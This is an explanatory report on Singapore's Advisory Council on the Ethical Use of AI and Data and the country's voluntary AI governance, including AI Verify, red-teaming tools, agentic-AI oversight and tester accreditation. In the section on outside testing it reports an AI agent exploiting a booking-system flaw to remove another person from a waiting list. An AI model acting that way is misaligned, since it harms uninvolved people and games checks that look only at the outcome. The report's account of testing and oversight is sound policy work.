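# Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data and the country's voluntary approach to AI governance

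## What was the Advisory Council, and what was it asked to do?

In June 2018 the government of Singapore announced an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data. The eleven-member panel, made up mostly of business executives, was led by V.K. Rajah, a former Attorney-General. It was asked to advise the government on how companies should use artificial intelligence and to help write voluntary guidance for them. Singapore has since governed AI mostly through voluntary frameworks and testing tools rather than a general statute. *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) found that, as of January 2025, Singapore had no law on the use of AI in general and there was no indication that one was coming soon.

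Two state bodies do most of this work. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) promotes the digital economy and regulates telecommunications and media. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) enforces the data protection law. The Personal Data Protection Act 2012 designates IMDA as the PDPC, according to a footnote in PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), the first major guidance on which the Council advised. So the organisation that wants more companies to use AI also enforces the rules on how those companies handle personal data.

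Guidance of this kind is soft law, meaning a rule that has no binding legal force but aims to influence conduct. Allen and colleagues take this definition from the legal scholar Jerrold Soh and his co-authors. Codes of practice, circulars and guidelines all count as soft law. A company that disregards a voluntary AI framework breaks no law by doing so, but it must still obey the data protection act, and people harmed by its systems can still sue in contract or tort.

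### Three initiatives in June 2018

S. Iswaran, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced the Council on 5 June 2018 at Innovfest Unbound, a technology conference. IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018), the fact sheet for the speech, lists the Council with two related projects. PDPC released a discussion paper on the responsible development and adoption of AI, which the Council was to use to frame its deliberations. Singapore Management University was to host a five-year research programme on the governance of AI and data, partly to support the Council.

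The discussion paper already recommended that decisions made with the help of AI be explainable, transparent and fair to consumers, and that AI systems be "human-centric", meaning that human interests come first in their design and use. It also sketched how a company might put those principles into practice, from setting objectives and assigning responsibility within the firm to assessing risk and dealing with customers. The university programme opened in September 2018 as the Centre for AI and Data Governance. *How to address the AI Governance discussion* (Remolina Leon and Seah, 2019) reports that it received a grant of S$4.5 million from the National Research Foundation and IMDA.

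In an interview for ITU News' *How Singapore aims to ensure consumer trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Yeong Zee Kin, then an assistant chief executive at IMDA, explained why the government had sought advice instead of passing a law. Yeong argued that legislation would be premature and could stifle innovation, because the technology was young and businesses had only begun to explore it. But Yeong also thought that consumers' worries about algorithmic decisions were real, and that it was better to start discussing them than to wait for something to go wrong. The Council's recommendations, Yeong added, would inform the government about "any need for future regulation". On this account, the voluntary approach was provisional, suited to an early stage of the technology, and the Council was one way the government might learn that this stage had passed.

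The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency on 12 November 2018, before the Council had held a meeting. The Authority had its own committee on these topics, which had planned to draw on the same PDPC paper.

### A mandate to advise

The minister appointed the members. IMDA set out their task in full on 30 August 2018, in IMDA's *Composition of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The Council would advise IMDA and work with it on the responsible development and deployment of AI, and help it consult people outside government:

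- the ethics boards of companies, on problems arising from private-sector use of AI and data;
- consumer representatives, on what consumers expect and will accept;
- investors, on the need to weigh ethics when they decide which AI businesses to fund.

It would also help the government develop ethics standards and reference frameworks, and publish guidelines, practical guides and codes of practice "for the voluntary adoption by the industry". The June fact sheet had mentioned two supporting panels, one of legal and technical experts and one of international experts. The August wording was looser. A secretariat would support the Council, which would "be able to tap on" such experts.

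The Council's role was to advise, consult and persuade. Its published terms gave it no power to make binding rules, license products, or investigate or fine companies. If it concluded that a commercial use of AI was unethical, it could tell the government and publish guidance, but the company could continue unless an existing law prohibited that use.

The Council's remit also excluded the state's own use of AI. Yeong described its subject as the legal, ethical and policy issues that arise from data-driven technology in the private sector.

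### Who sat on it

IMDA's *Council Members of the Advisory Council on the Ethical use of AI*, the annex to the August announcement, gives eleven names with their affiliations, Rajah's included. Sorted by affiliation, they fall out like this:

| Background | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Global technology firms | 3 | Jenni Aldrich (Google), Andreas Ebert (Microsoft), Sara Yu Siying (Alibaba) |
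| Local companies | 3 | Piyush Gupta (DBS, a bank), Chen Wei (Social Credits), Hamidah Aidillah Mustafa (Parrot Social) |
| Investors | 2 | Chia Song Hwee (Temasek International), Amit Anand (Jungle Ventures) |
| Academia | 1 | Chan Heng Chee (Singapore University of Technology and Design) |
| Public research computing | 1 | Peter Ho (National Supercomputing Centre steering committee) |
| Law | 1 | V.K. Rajah, chairman (Essex Court Chambers Duxton) |
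| Consumer or social organisations | 0 | None by affiliation |

How to classify Social Credits and Parrot Social is a judgement call, since the annex names the firms but doesn't describe what they do. However they are classified, eight of the eleven seats went to people from companies or investment firms. Temasek is owned by the Singaporean state, so "business" here is not always private.

The zero in the last row may not mean that nobody represented consumers. In June IMDA had promised "representatives for consumer interest", and in August it counted advocates of social and consumer interests among the members. The annex does not identify these advocates, and it lists nobody with a consumer association, trade union or charity beside their name. One or more members may have filled the role in a personal capacity. The government itself called the Council "industry-led" in its 2019 AI strategy.

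### The first meeting and the Model Framework

The Council first met on 30 November 2018. The only public account is an IMDA press release, *Inaugural meeting of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use*. Members discussed the PDPC paper from June, suggested many improvements to the draft framework, and called for broader consultation on it. IMDA promised an updated draft soon but did not publish the suggestions, so it is unclear whether Google's lawyer and the chief executive of DBS wanted the same changes, or whether anyone pressed for something stricter.

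Less than eight weeks later, on 23 January 2019, Singapore launched the Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework), its voluntary guide for companies that deploy AI, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. PDPC stated that, with the Council's advice, it was proposing the first edition for consultation. It used nearly the same words in the second edition, *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). Yeong had said in 2018 that turning the discussion paper into a model framework would be one of the Council's first tasks.

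It is harder to say how much the Council's advice changed the framework, which PDPC wrote. The framework's two guiding principles had already appeared in the June 2018 paper, which PDPC finished before the government had named any Council member except Rajah, so the Council as a whole cannot have originated them. If the Council had much influence, it was probably on the detail, and perhaps on the decision to put the first edition out for comment, which fits the Council's call for wider consultation. Industry also gave its views directly to PDPC, which thanked nineteen organisations for feedback on the first edition, nearly all of them companies or business associations. Three of them, DBS, Microsoft and Temasek, also had executives on the Council.

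### The 2019 National AI Strategy

In November 2019 the government put these efforts inside a larger plan. Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, unveiled it at the Singapore Fintech Festival, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore sets national AI strategy with focus on skills and ethics*. The full text, Smart Nation's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, comes from the state's digitalisation programme, and its emphasis is on putting AI to use. By 2030 Singapore was to be a leader in developing and deploying AI in sectors that matter to its citizens and businesses. The drafters argued that the technology itself is often ready, and that the bottleneck lies in redesigning processes, systems and regulation around it. They chose nine sectors and five first projects:

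- **Freight.** Software would plan truck routes and pool haulage jobs, so that fewer trucks make one leg of a trip empty.
- **Municipal services.** A chatbot would take residents' complaints and route each to the right agency, and sensors would catch faults in lifts before they happen.
- **Chronic disease.** A system called SELENA+ would read photographs of the retina for three eye conditions, and researchers would extend it to predict the risk of heart disease.
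- **Education.** Schools would try automated marking of English from 2020, and later software that adapts lessons to each pupil.
- **Border clearance.** Every traveller would pass through automated immigration, while AI helped officers to assess travellers' risk before arrival.

Five "enablers" were to support the projects: partnership between researchers, industry and government; talent; data; a "progressive and trusted environment"; and international collaboration. Ethics falls under the trusted environment. According to the document, greater trust in AI makes it possible to test and deploy the technology at scale, and regulation has to balance innovation against citizens' interests. Allen and colleagues likewise read the official approach as treating governance and risk as prerequisites for unlocking benefits the government already assumes. Their reading is fair, since the document lists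 AI governance fourth among five things that help adoption.

The strategy names the Council under the heading of citizens' trust. The Council was to alert the government to issues from the commercial deployment of AI that might need "policy or regulatory attention", and to advise industry on responsible development and deployment. The strategy then turns to the Model Framework and lists work still to be done: governance frameworks for particular sectors, tools that make AI systems explainable, training and certification in AI ethics, and guides for companies to assess themselves. It does not assign any of these to the Council by name. The Singapore Computer Society, a professional body, was to oversee the training. Overall direction went to a new National AI Office, which MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Unveiled*, the official announcement, dates to 1 October 2019.

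The Council's remit looks narrow compared with the five projects. Border clearance, municipal services and state schooling are government functions, which a council for "commercial deployment" did not obviously cover. People who dislike how an algorithm processes them at the airport cannot switch to another provider. The government had also committed more than S$500 million to AI research, innovation and enterprise, about a hundred times the grant for the university's governance programme.

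The government replaced the 2019 plan with a second version in December 2023 and updated that version in May 2026, according to Smart Nation's *National AI Strategy*. A National AI Council under Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has directed the work since February 2026. It is a committee of ministers and is separate from the Advisory Council.

### What the Council did next

The fullest official account of the Council's work is a one-page written reply to Parliament from the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI, 2020). In February 2020 the MP Murali Pillai asked for an update on the Council, which he described as a council on the ethical use of data obtained from people for commercial purposes without their specific knowledge or consent. The ministry replied that the Council had made "a good start". It had gathered industry views, advised on both editions of the Model Framework, and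 given input to a self-assessment guide and a collection of company case studies, which the government released with the second edition in January 2020. It was also encouraging companies to adopt the framework and guiding the university research programme. The ministry did not say how often the Council had met, give an example of advice the government had accepted or rejected, or address the MP's point about consent.

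One later project seems to have started with the Council itself. The Model Framework had left the effects of AI on employment for separate study. In the preface to PDPC's *A Guide to Job Redesign in the Age of AI* (2020), Chan Heng Chee recalled that in 2019 the Council invited the research centre she chaired to suggest ways of easing such technology into the workplace. The guide came out in December 2020, with a foreword by Rajah as the Council's chairman. It describes a process in which an employer breaks a job into tasks (an information security analyst has eleven), judges what AI could do for each and whether it should, asks managers and staff which tasks they value, sets a timetable, and then rebuilds a job out of the result. The guide says explicitly that it does not suggest a moral obligation against retrenchment and does not cover the ethics of hiring or firing. Those are large exclusions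 for a project that an ethics council had prompted, but they fit the Council's founding mandate, which was about helping businesses adopt AI in a way that people would accept.

Few public records mention the Council after 2020. The government launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing toolkit, in 2022. MDDI's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* includes a statement by Chia Song Hwee of Temasek, who welcomed the toolkit as a member of the Council. Google mentioned its contribution to the Council in a set of company comments on the toolkit that IMDA published. These statements show that the Council still had at least one member in 2022, but not that it was involved in AI Verify. No later meeting, report, appointment or notice of closure has come to light, but this absence is not evidence that the government dissolved the Council.

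## How do Singapore's voluntary frameworks and testing tools work?

Since 2019 Singapore has published three voluntary frameworks: one for conventional AI, one for generative AI and one for AI agents. It has also built tools that companies can use to test their own systems and, more recently, a scheme for finding outside testers.

### The Model Framework

PDPC intended the Model Framework for organisations of any size or sector that deploy AI at scale. It does not cover firms whose office software merely gained an AI feature in an update. The framework keeps the two principles of the 2018 discussion paper, that decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be human-centric. PDPC concedes that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible, but asks companies to come as close as they can.

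The practical advice covers four areas. Under internal governance, a company decides who is responsible for each stage of an AI system and brings AI into its existing risk management. Mastercard, one of PDPC's examples, scores every proposed use of AI for risk. A council of executives and data scientists reviews the high-risk ones, and the rest go ahead without review. Under human involvement, the company decides how much control people keep over the system's decisions. Under operations management, it records where its data came from, checks for bias, and tests and retunes its models. Under communication, it tells people that it uses AI and gives them a way to respond. At the drug company MSD, a chatbot that answers employees' IT questions passes the conversation to a person after three failed attempts.

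PDPC's most definite method is the one for human involvement. It distinguishes three levels:

- human-in-the-loop, where the system recommends and nothing happens until a person decides;
- human-over-the-loop, where the system acts while a person watches and can take over;
- human-out-of-the-loop, where the system acts and nobody can override it.

To choose between them, a company estimates how likely a wrong decision is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be. An online shop, for example, might want software to recommend food products based on customers' browsing and purchases. Bad recommendations may be common, but the harm is slight because customers don't have to buy the products. PDPC therefore concludes that the shop can leave people out of the loop, provided it reviews that choice regularly. If a doctor uses software to suggest diagnoses for an unfamiliar condition, however,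 a wrong diagnosis could injure the patient, perhaps permanently, so the doctor makes the final decision. The software also has to show which factors it used and how much each one counted, so that the doctor has a basis for disagreeing with it.

PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a two-page guide, reduces this to a scale on which human involvement rises with the severity and probability of harm. Neither document sets a cut-off, so companies have to use their own judgement in most real cases, which lie between the shop and the doctor. DBS applied the method to software that looks for money laundering and chose human-over-the-loop, according to Computer Weekly. PDPC also lets companies consider whether harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible, which it isn't in high-speed trading. The weak point is that the company estimating the harm also stands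 to save money by automating the decision.

PDPC says that following the framework helps a company show that it handles data accountably, but the framework does not cover legal liability for AI. In the second edition, PDPC thanked 38 organisations for feedback, twice as many as in the first, and most were again companies.

### AI Verify

A company can say that it follows the Model Framework, but its customers have little way to check. IMDA and PDPC built AI Verify to fill this gap and released a pilot version in May 2022. It consists of a checklist and software that the company runs on its own computers, so neither the model nor the data has to leave the company. By the launch, ten companies had tested or commented on it, including DBS, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In the launch release, MDDI credits the Advisory Council with guiding the work but does not describe the guidance. This is still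 firmer evidence of the Council's involvement than Chia Song Hwee's message of welcome.

The checklist covers eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and a single principle covering inclusive growth and social and environmental well-being. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, a post from the time of the launch, lists only eight. Security, data governance and the well-being principle had been added by June 2023. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, Singapore works with principles that other countries already use because it expects to follow global rules on AI more than to set them.

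Process checks apply to all eleven principles. In the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the current version of the checklist, each check has an outcome to aim for, a process for reaching it, and the evidence that would prove it. For example, one transparency check is that people affected by an automated decision learn what led to it. A shop could meet this check by showing customers the line "You are being shown this product because you bought this item" and keeping a copy as evidence. The company marks each check yes, no or not applicable, and can add an explanation.

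Technical tests, in which the software examines the model itself, exist for only three principles:

- for explainability, the software ranks the model's inputs by how much each contributes to its predictions;
- for robustness, it alters the test data and measures how far accuracy falls;
- for fairness, it compares the model's error rates between groups that the company selects, such as men and women.

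AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) illustrates the result with a mock model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. The summary page shows that all three technical tests ran successfully and that the fictional company completed its 85 process checks, with 32 marked yes, 29 no and 24 not applicable. However, the detailed results show that the model performs poorly. It is right 50% of the time, about as good as a coin toss if half the applicants default, and its accuracy drops to 26% on the altered data. Age, gender and race rank third, fourth and fifth among its eight inputs. The fairness test shows only small gaps in error rates between the two gender groups, but the company selected only gender for this test, so the results include no comparison by race.

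So a "successful" test is one that the software finished running, and a third of the answers on a completed checklist can be "no". A bank with this model could truthfully announce that it had completed an AI Verify report. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) says that the tool does not define ethical standards, "i.e. no pass or fail". Companies set their own benchmarks. A report is still useful to a customer or regulator who reads past the summary, because it records poor results in a standard format, but the company decides whether to share it.

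In 2023 the software could not test generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation extended the checklist to generative systems in May 2025, and its website now lists 106 checks. The foundation also offers a separate open-source tool, Project Moonshot, for technical tests of large language models. It combines benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) with red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce unwanted output.

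### The AI Verify Foundation

In June 2023 the government made AI Verify open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it further. The Foundation aims to get companies and programmers around the world to build AI testing tools together, share good practice and promote testing. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes it as a not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA, which makes it less independent of the state than the word "foundation" might suggest.

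Companies also have a large say in AI Verify. iTnews Asia's *IMDA sets up AI Verify Foundation* reports that seven premier members would guide the foundation's strategy and the development of AI Verify: IMDA, IBM, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, which is Temasek's AI centre. More than 60 general members joined at the start, including Adobe, Meta and Singapore Airlines. By May 2026 the Singapore government counted more than 250 corporate members. The membership figure is good evidence that companies want to be associated with the project, but it doesn't show how many of them run the tests on their own products.

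### The Generative AI Framework

Generative models made the 2020 advice incomplete. The Model Framework assumes that a company knows its own system fairly well, but a bank that builds a chatbot on another firm's language model may know little about how that firm trained it. The Foundation and IMDA published the Generative AI Framework in May 2024, after a 2023 discussion paper and a public consultation from 16 January to 15 March 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Expands Its AI Governance Approach to Include Generative AI* (2024). Contributors included Google, Meta, OpenAI, the safety research group Apollo Research, the US Department of Commerce, and film and recording industry associations.

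AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) has nine parts, or "dimensions":

| Dimension | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Divide responsibility between developers, deployers and cloud providers |
| Data | Clarify the rules on personal data and copyright; improve data quality |
| Trusted development and deployment | Adopt common safety practices and disclose them, like a food label |
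| Incident reporting | Set up channels for reporting flaws and failures |
| Testing and assurance | Develop independent testing to common standards |
| Security | Protect models against new kinds of attack |
| Content provenance | Mark AI-generated content so that people can recognise it |
| Safety and alignment research | Invest more, and cooperate across borders |
| AI for public good | Widen access, train workers, limit environmental costs |

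Much of this is addressed to governments and the industry as a whole, so it is more an agenda than a manual for one company. On accountability, the basic principle is that whoever controls a part of the system should be responsible for that part. Cloud computing already works this way. The provider secures the infrastructure, the customer secures the application it runs there, and a published document sets out who does what. The Foundation wants model developers to lead in drawing up similar divisions for AI, but it leaves the details, which are the hard part, for later.

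No such division will cover every case, so the Foundation also considers what happens after something goes wrong. Some developers, including Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI, already promise to cover certain customers' losses from copyright claims. For harms that are harder to assign, the Foundation suggests updating the law so that victims can get compensation more easily. It also raises the idea of no-fault insurance, which pays regardless of who caused the damage. The recommendation to change liability law is notable because it comes from a voluntary framework partly written by an industry body.

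The incident-reporting proposal is based on cybersecurity practice. Before any harm occurs, outside researchers should be able to report a flaw to the developer, who has a fixed period to fix and publish it, typically 90 days for ordinary software. After an incident, the company should report it internally and, depending on how severe it was and how far AI was involved, to the public and the government. This requires a definition of a severe incident. The Foundation cites the EU's definition and 15-day reporting deadline as one reference point but sets neither for Singapore.

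The Foundation treats how to conduct third-party testing and who should conduct it as separate questions. Outside testers would at first use the same benchmarks as the developers, then move to common standards as these matured. Eventually, an accreditation scheme could certify that testers are competent and independent.

### The Agentic AI Framework

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task over several steps, for example by searching files, updating a customer database or making a payment. A chatbot's mistake is usually a bad answer that a person can still catch, but an agent may already have sent money by the time someone notices the mistake. IMDA published a framework for organisations that deploy agents on 22 January 2026, with feedback from government agencies and companies, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).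 More than 60 companies sent comments for a revised version in May.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) sets out four things for a company to do: limit the risks before deployment, keep people accountable, apply technical controls throughout, and equip users to use agents responsibly. To judge the risk, the company looks separately at what an agent can do (its "action-space") and how freely it can decide what to do (its autonomy). An agent that follows a fixed procedure and can read a database but not change it has little of either, while one that controls a web browser and works out its own plan has a lot of both. The company can reduce the risk by taking away tools and permissions or by prescribing the steps the agent follows.

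The shop in the 2020 Model Framework picks one level of human oversight for its recommendation system, but for agents IMDA recommends checkpoints within the task. An agent might work alone until it is about to delete data or pay more than a set amount, and then wait for approval. IMDA accepts that people cannot watch every step once a company runs many agents. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. The May version therefore suggests monitoring how often human reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take to respond, since someone who approves everything within two seconds is probably not checking the agent's work.

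Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* points out that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The standard of care they must meet is less clear. In August 2026 the MP Cai Yinzhou asked which standard applies when agents act without human review of each decision. MDDI (2026) answered that companies should have designated oversight roles, meaningful human accountability, and controls in proportion to the risk. Its reply did not name a legal standard or address Cai's question about whether AI Verify would cover agents.

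### Testing by outsiders

Independent testing, proposed in 2024, now takes place in the Foundation's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where specialist firms test companies' generative and agentic AI applications for risks. The sandbox had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. That is few compared with the 10,000 enterprises that the Singapore government plans to help adopt AI over three years, but the sandbox also helps work out how such tests should be done. IMDA put the lessons into a "starter kit" for testing applications built on language models. A chatbot information card followed in July 2026.

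A second starter kit, for agents, came out on 14 October 2026. IMDA drew on the sandbox, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and consultations with more than 20 industry participants. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the guide's four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and the agent's logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. The guide also advises testers to examine everything an agent does during a task, not just the final output. Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, gave the example of an agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list. Someone who checked only whether the agent had moved its user up the list would have marked that as a success.

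On the same day, the Foundation named AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan as the first five firms in its AI Tester Accreditation Programme. The Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the terms. The Foundation checks a firm's technical methods against guidelines such as the first starter kit, and also reviews its track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts twelve months. It covers only the kinds of test the firm has shown it can do, and it does not certify that any product the firm has tested is safe. A test result no longer applies if the client changes its system after the test.

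In 2024 the Foundation wanted accreditation to ensure that testers were independent as well as competent. The criteria it published before the launch do not require independence from the client, who chooses the tester and presumably pays it. The testers are also close to the people who write the guidance. Knovel and PwC contributed case studies to the Agentic AI Framework, and MDDI's announcement of that framework quotes Resaro's co-chief executive praising it. Such closeness is hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists, and it doesn't make the tests bad.

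### Three bodies with similar names

The Advisory Council, the AI Verify Foundation and the National AI Council have different members and do different work.

| | Advisory Council | AI Verify Foundation | National AI Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up | June 2018 | June 2023 | February 2026 |
| Members | Eleven people, mostly business executives, chaired by V.K. Rajah | More than 250 companies; IMDA and six firms as premier members at the launch | Ministers, chaired by Prime Minister Lawrence Wong |
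| Task | Advise on the commercial use of AI and help write voluntary guidance | Develop testing tools and accredit testing firms | Build AI capabilities, speed up adoption and make Singapore an AI hub |

The National AI Council has by far the most power and the widest task. It leads national "missions" to transform manufacturing, finance, transport links and healthcare with AI, and the government does not mention ethics advice when describing its purpose. The Foundation is closer to the Advisory Council in subject and membership. Google, Microsoft and Temasek each had an executive on the Advisory Council, and all three became premier members of the Foundation, Temasek through Aicadium. But there is no evidence that the Foundation formally took over from the Advisory Council, which is also missing from the long list of contributors to the Generative AI Framework.

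## How has the approach been received abroad?

Singapore wanted foreign attention for this work from the start. In 2019, it entered its AI governance initiatives for an international prize. ITU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance and Ethics Initiatives in Singapore*, the project file for the entry, says the initiatives aim to balance innovation with consumer trust and to "develop international thought leadership in AI governance and ethics". It also claims that any jurisdiction could replicate them. A year later, the government believed its approach could be a "common global reference point", according to OpenGov Asia's *Singapore Launches New AI Initiatives at World Economic Forum*.

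Those are the government's hopes for its own policy, and the outside evidence that they came true varies a lot in strength. A prize is the weakest evidence, because it shows only that judges liked a description of the work. The evidence is stronger when other governments copy the text, and stronger still when foreign companies and regulators rely on the tools, but there is the least evidence of that last kind.

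### The 2019 prize

The Council's clearest foreign recognition came on 9 April 2019, when Singapore won the "Ethical Dimensions of the Information Society" category of the World Summit on the Information Society Prizes, a contest for digital projects. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, runs the forum behind the prizes with three other UN bodies. According to IMDA's *Singapore wins international award for its artificial intelligence governance and ethics initiatives* (2019), the award was for the Model Framework, the Advisory Council and the research programme at Singapore Management University.

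The prize is little evidence of whether the approach worked. The framework was eleven weeks old and still listed as a draft in the entry, and the Council had held its first meeting less than five months earlier. The contest drew 1,140 nominations in 18 categories. Online voting cut each category from twenty projects to five, and an expert panel then chose the winner. Singapore's rivals included a Bangladeshi phone service that checks ages to prevent child marriage and an American product for data protection compliance. Judging by their titles, none of the other four finalists was a national AI policy, so the panel was not choosing between Singapore's approach and another country's.

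S. Iswaran, the minister, nevertheless called the win an "affirmation of our approach", and Rajah congratulated the government on the Council's behalf. Remolina Leon and Seah mention the award near the start of their account of Singapore's strategy, but they worked at the university centre that was part of the winning entry.

### What Southeast Asia copied

The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* is much better evidence. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2024) issued this voluntary guide for its members, which were then ten states. The bloc's digital ministers endorsed it at a meeting in Singapore on 1 and 2 February 2024, according to a business bulletin from ASEAN (2024).

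The drafters mention the Model Framework as one example of existing work, but a comparison of the two texts shows that they took a great deal from it. Both documents advise companies in four areas, under identical headings, and the sentences introducing those areas match almost word for word. Both offer a method for "determining acceptable risks and identifying an appropriate level of human involvement". They also share incidental examples, in which human approval is unfeasible in high-speed trading and impractical in driverless vehicles, and a popular stock-picking program could make markets more volatile because too many people follow it at once.

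| | Model Framework (2020) | ASEAN Guide (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Organisations that deploy AI at scale | Developers, deployers and governments |
| Principles | Two | Seven, among them security, privacy and accountability |
| Areas of advice | Four | The same four |
| Human involvement | Three levels | The same three |
| Judging harm | Grid of probability and severity | The same grid, plus three tiers of risk |
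| Advice to governments | None | Skills, research, start-ups, public awareness, a regional working group |

The risk tiers in the ASEAN version don't quite fit the material around them. In PDPC's hypothetical example, an online shop can recommend food without human oversight because a bad suggestion does little harm, however common such suggestions are. The ASEAN version puts a system in the top tier, under tight human control, if the severity "and/or" the probability of harm is high. Read literally, that could include the shop's software. ASEAN probably didn't intend this, since its guide elsewhere treats shopping recommendations as much less sensitive than medical care. ASEAN seems to have added a second way of grading risk without checking it against the first.

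National Law Review adds that the risk assessment template in the guide's annex was adapted from one by Singapore's data protection regulator. Two of the six case studies also come from the Singapore government. One describes how the government reviews its own language-model products. Teams can experiment freely, but need approval from a central group before testing a product on outside users and again before releasing it.

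Besides Singapore's framework, ASEAN's drafters consulted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. PDPC had already revised the Model Framework in 2020, partly in response to feedback from expert groups at the European Commission and the OECD. Principles such as fairness and transparency were widely shared by the time ASEAN drafted its guide, and ASEAN took from Singapore the practical steps a company should follow.

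ASEAN (2025) borrowed from Singapore again when it extended the guide to generative AI. The extended guide's policy recommendations begin with accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, and testing and assurance, which are the first five dimensions of Singapore's Generative AI Framework, with the same names and in the same order. One of its four case studies is on Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's tool for testing language models.

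Singapore clearly influenced the guide's text, but its influence on conduct is much harder to see, because the guide is not binding and neighbours that copied its advice were still free to pass binding laws. *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance* (Trajano, 2025) found in September that no ASEAN member had a dedicated, binding AI law. But Thailand was already considering one that drew on the EU's approach, with compulsory registration of high-risk systems and penalties for firms that fail to comply. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025.

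### Comparisons with the EU and Japan

The Netherlands Enterprise Agency, a government body, commissioned *Singapore's AI Ecosystem* (Verstappen, 2025), a study of AI research, industry and policy in Singapore. The study compares Singapore with the European Union, whose AI Act is a binding law that sorts AI systems into four levels of risk.

Verstappen finds that Singapore can revise its guidance faster and fit it more closely to each industry. For example, Singapore's financial rules bar banks from promoting cryptocurrency trading to the public, so a bank has to make sure its chatbot doesn't either, while a hospital's chatbot poses no such problem. Sectoral regulators can deal with such risks one at a time, whereas the EU's broad categories tend to obscure the differences between them.

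The EU does better than Singapore on whose interests it puts first, because its law starts from health, safety and fundamental rights. Verstappen thinks this helps to build public trust. Singapore writes its guidance with industry, and Verstappen repeats the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's criticism that this gives the most influence to the companies with the least interest in regulation. But Verstappen doesn't think a statute is enough on its own, because companies may comply with imposed rules without accepting the reasons for them. Such rules therefore need strong enforcement.

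This comparison covers the design of the two systems and does not measure how companies behave under either. The academics, industry leaders and policy professionals Verstappen interviewed described Singapore's approach to risk as "rational and pragmatic" and its frameworks as useful guardrails. Many people in those groups have a stake in a system that consults them. The study also had the diplomatic purpose of identifying opportunities for European partners to work with Singapore.

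Hagemann's *From Soft Law to Soft Power* (2024) compares Singapore with Japan, focusing more on influence than on protection. Hagemann argues that a government can shape the debate abroad by publishing voluntary guidance early, without waiting for its legislature. Both countries relied on such guidance at home but promoted it through different channels. Japan used its 2023 G7 presidency to win agreement on the Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers. Singapore, which is not a G7 member, worked through ASEAN, a digital trade agreement with Chile and New Zealand, and direct contacts with the United States.

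Hagemann also warns that companies may be left unsure of their legal position in the long run, and that critics can accuse agencies of bypassing the normal process for making rules. He wrote the paper in a personal capacity, but he works on AI policy at IBM, a premier member of the AI Verify Foundation, and a centre for industry self-regulation funded the paper. He notes that few people have studied the frameworks' effects within the two countries, and he does not do so either. The comparison is also dated, since Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, although that law mainly promotes the technology and sets no penalties.

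### Shared tools and standards

In late 2023 IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finished a "crosswalk" between their frameworks, which sets the recommendations side by side so that a company that has followed one can see how much of the other it has already covered. The published mapping links NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, to AI Verify, although Hagemann describes the Singaporean framework as the Model Framework.

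This is better evidence than a prize, because a foreign agency had to work through the details and put its name to the result. It could save companies that sell in both countries some duplicated paperwork. However, it does not oblige American regulators or customers to accept an AI Verify report, and Hagemann is clear that nobody can enforce it.

Singapore is also involved in work on ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for testing generative AI. A technical standard can spread further than a national framework because buyers can write it into contracts and governments can refer to it in law. If such a standard includes Singapore's testing methods, foreign companies may use them without knowing about AI Verify, and this influence would last longer than that gained by having many foreign members at the Foundation.

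### Safety research and the United Nations

Singapore also hosts talks on AI safety. In April 2025 it brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for technical research. The resulting Singapore Consensus divides the work into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of them once they are in use. Rival countries and companies can cooperate on such research without giving up commercial secrets, and they have reason to, since all of them lose if nobody knows how to detect or stop a dangerous system. A second meeting followed in May 2026. The meetings show that Singapore can bring rivals together, but attending one does not imply endorsement of the Model Framework.

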